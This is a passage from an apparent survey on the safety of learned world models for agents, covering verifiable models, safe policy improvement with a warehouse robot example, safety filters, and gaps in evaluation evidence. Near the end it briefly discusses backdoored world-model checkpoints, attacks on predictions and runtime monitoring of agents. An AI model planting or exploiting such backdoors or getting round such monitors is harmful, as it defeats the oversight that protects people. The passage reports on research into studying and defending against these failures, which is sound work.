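A proof could cover situations that nobody had tested. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) sets out a research programme for learning world models that a computer can verify, but explains that current methods need an accurate explicit model of everything relevant to safety, need to know the full dynamics, or don't scale to large problems. The first two requirements are a serious obstacle here because the user doesn't know whether the reused model is accurate.

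Safe policy improvement keeps every world model consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it does at least as well as the old one in all of them. In Delgrange's warehouse example, a robot trained in the main corridor finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts drive there, and the robot has never seen them. Under safe policy improvement, the robot would have to stay in the corridor, because some models with forklifts in the shortcut would still be consistent with the data.

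These guarantees work mainly in small problems where a program can list every state and action, and they need a lot of data. Recent theory extends them to deep networks, but Delgrange says this theory doesn't yet offer practical algorithms that use the world model to choose actions.

Another approach is to check each command just before the robot executes it. A safety filter changes a command if it can't verify that the robot will stay within a safe set of states. Wang and colleagues cite one such filter over learned components that researchers tested on a radio-controlled car. These filters can limit the harm from several forms of carry-over at once because they work without identifying why a command is dangerous. But their guarantees depend on assumptions about the dynamics and the size of disturbances, and a filter that relies on the same faulty camera or latent state as the planner can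 fail when the planner does.

### Where the evidence stops

Wang and colleagues' survey, which cites 163 works, sorts results into four levels. Some measure only a model's predictions, some show an effect on plans, some record what an agent did, and a few test monitoring or recovery in operation. Good results at one level don't guarantee good results at the next. For example, the survey cites work showing that more accurate one-step predictions don't always come with better control.

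Evidence about real behaviour often concerns ability more than safety. DayDreamer showed that physical robots can learn tasks through a world model, but not that they explored more safely. OccWorld predicts which space around a car will be occupied and plans a path from recorded data, but the reported tests didn't use those plans to drive a car. A monitoring study used prediction errors to detect anomalies while an agent was running, without establishing that the agent could then recover.

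For planted behaviour, Liu and colleagues found no standard benchmark that measures a world model's predictions under attack, and no reusable set of checkpoints with known backdoors for comparing repairs. Wang and colleagues found that most studies of models in operation test a single detector, controller switch or release, so there is little evidence on whether a safety result still holds after several rounds of retraining. None of the evaluation resources they examined measures the accuracy of the internal state, the ranking of plans, physical harm, timely intervention and recovery after an update together under one definition of a hazard.
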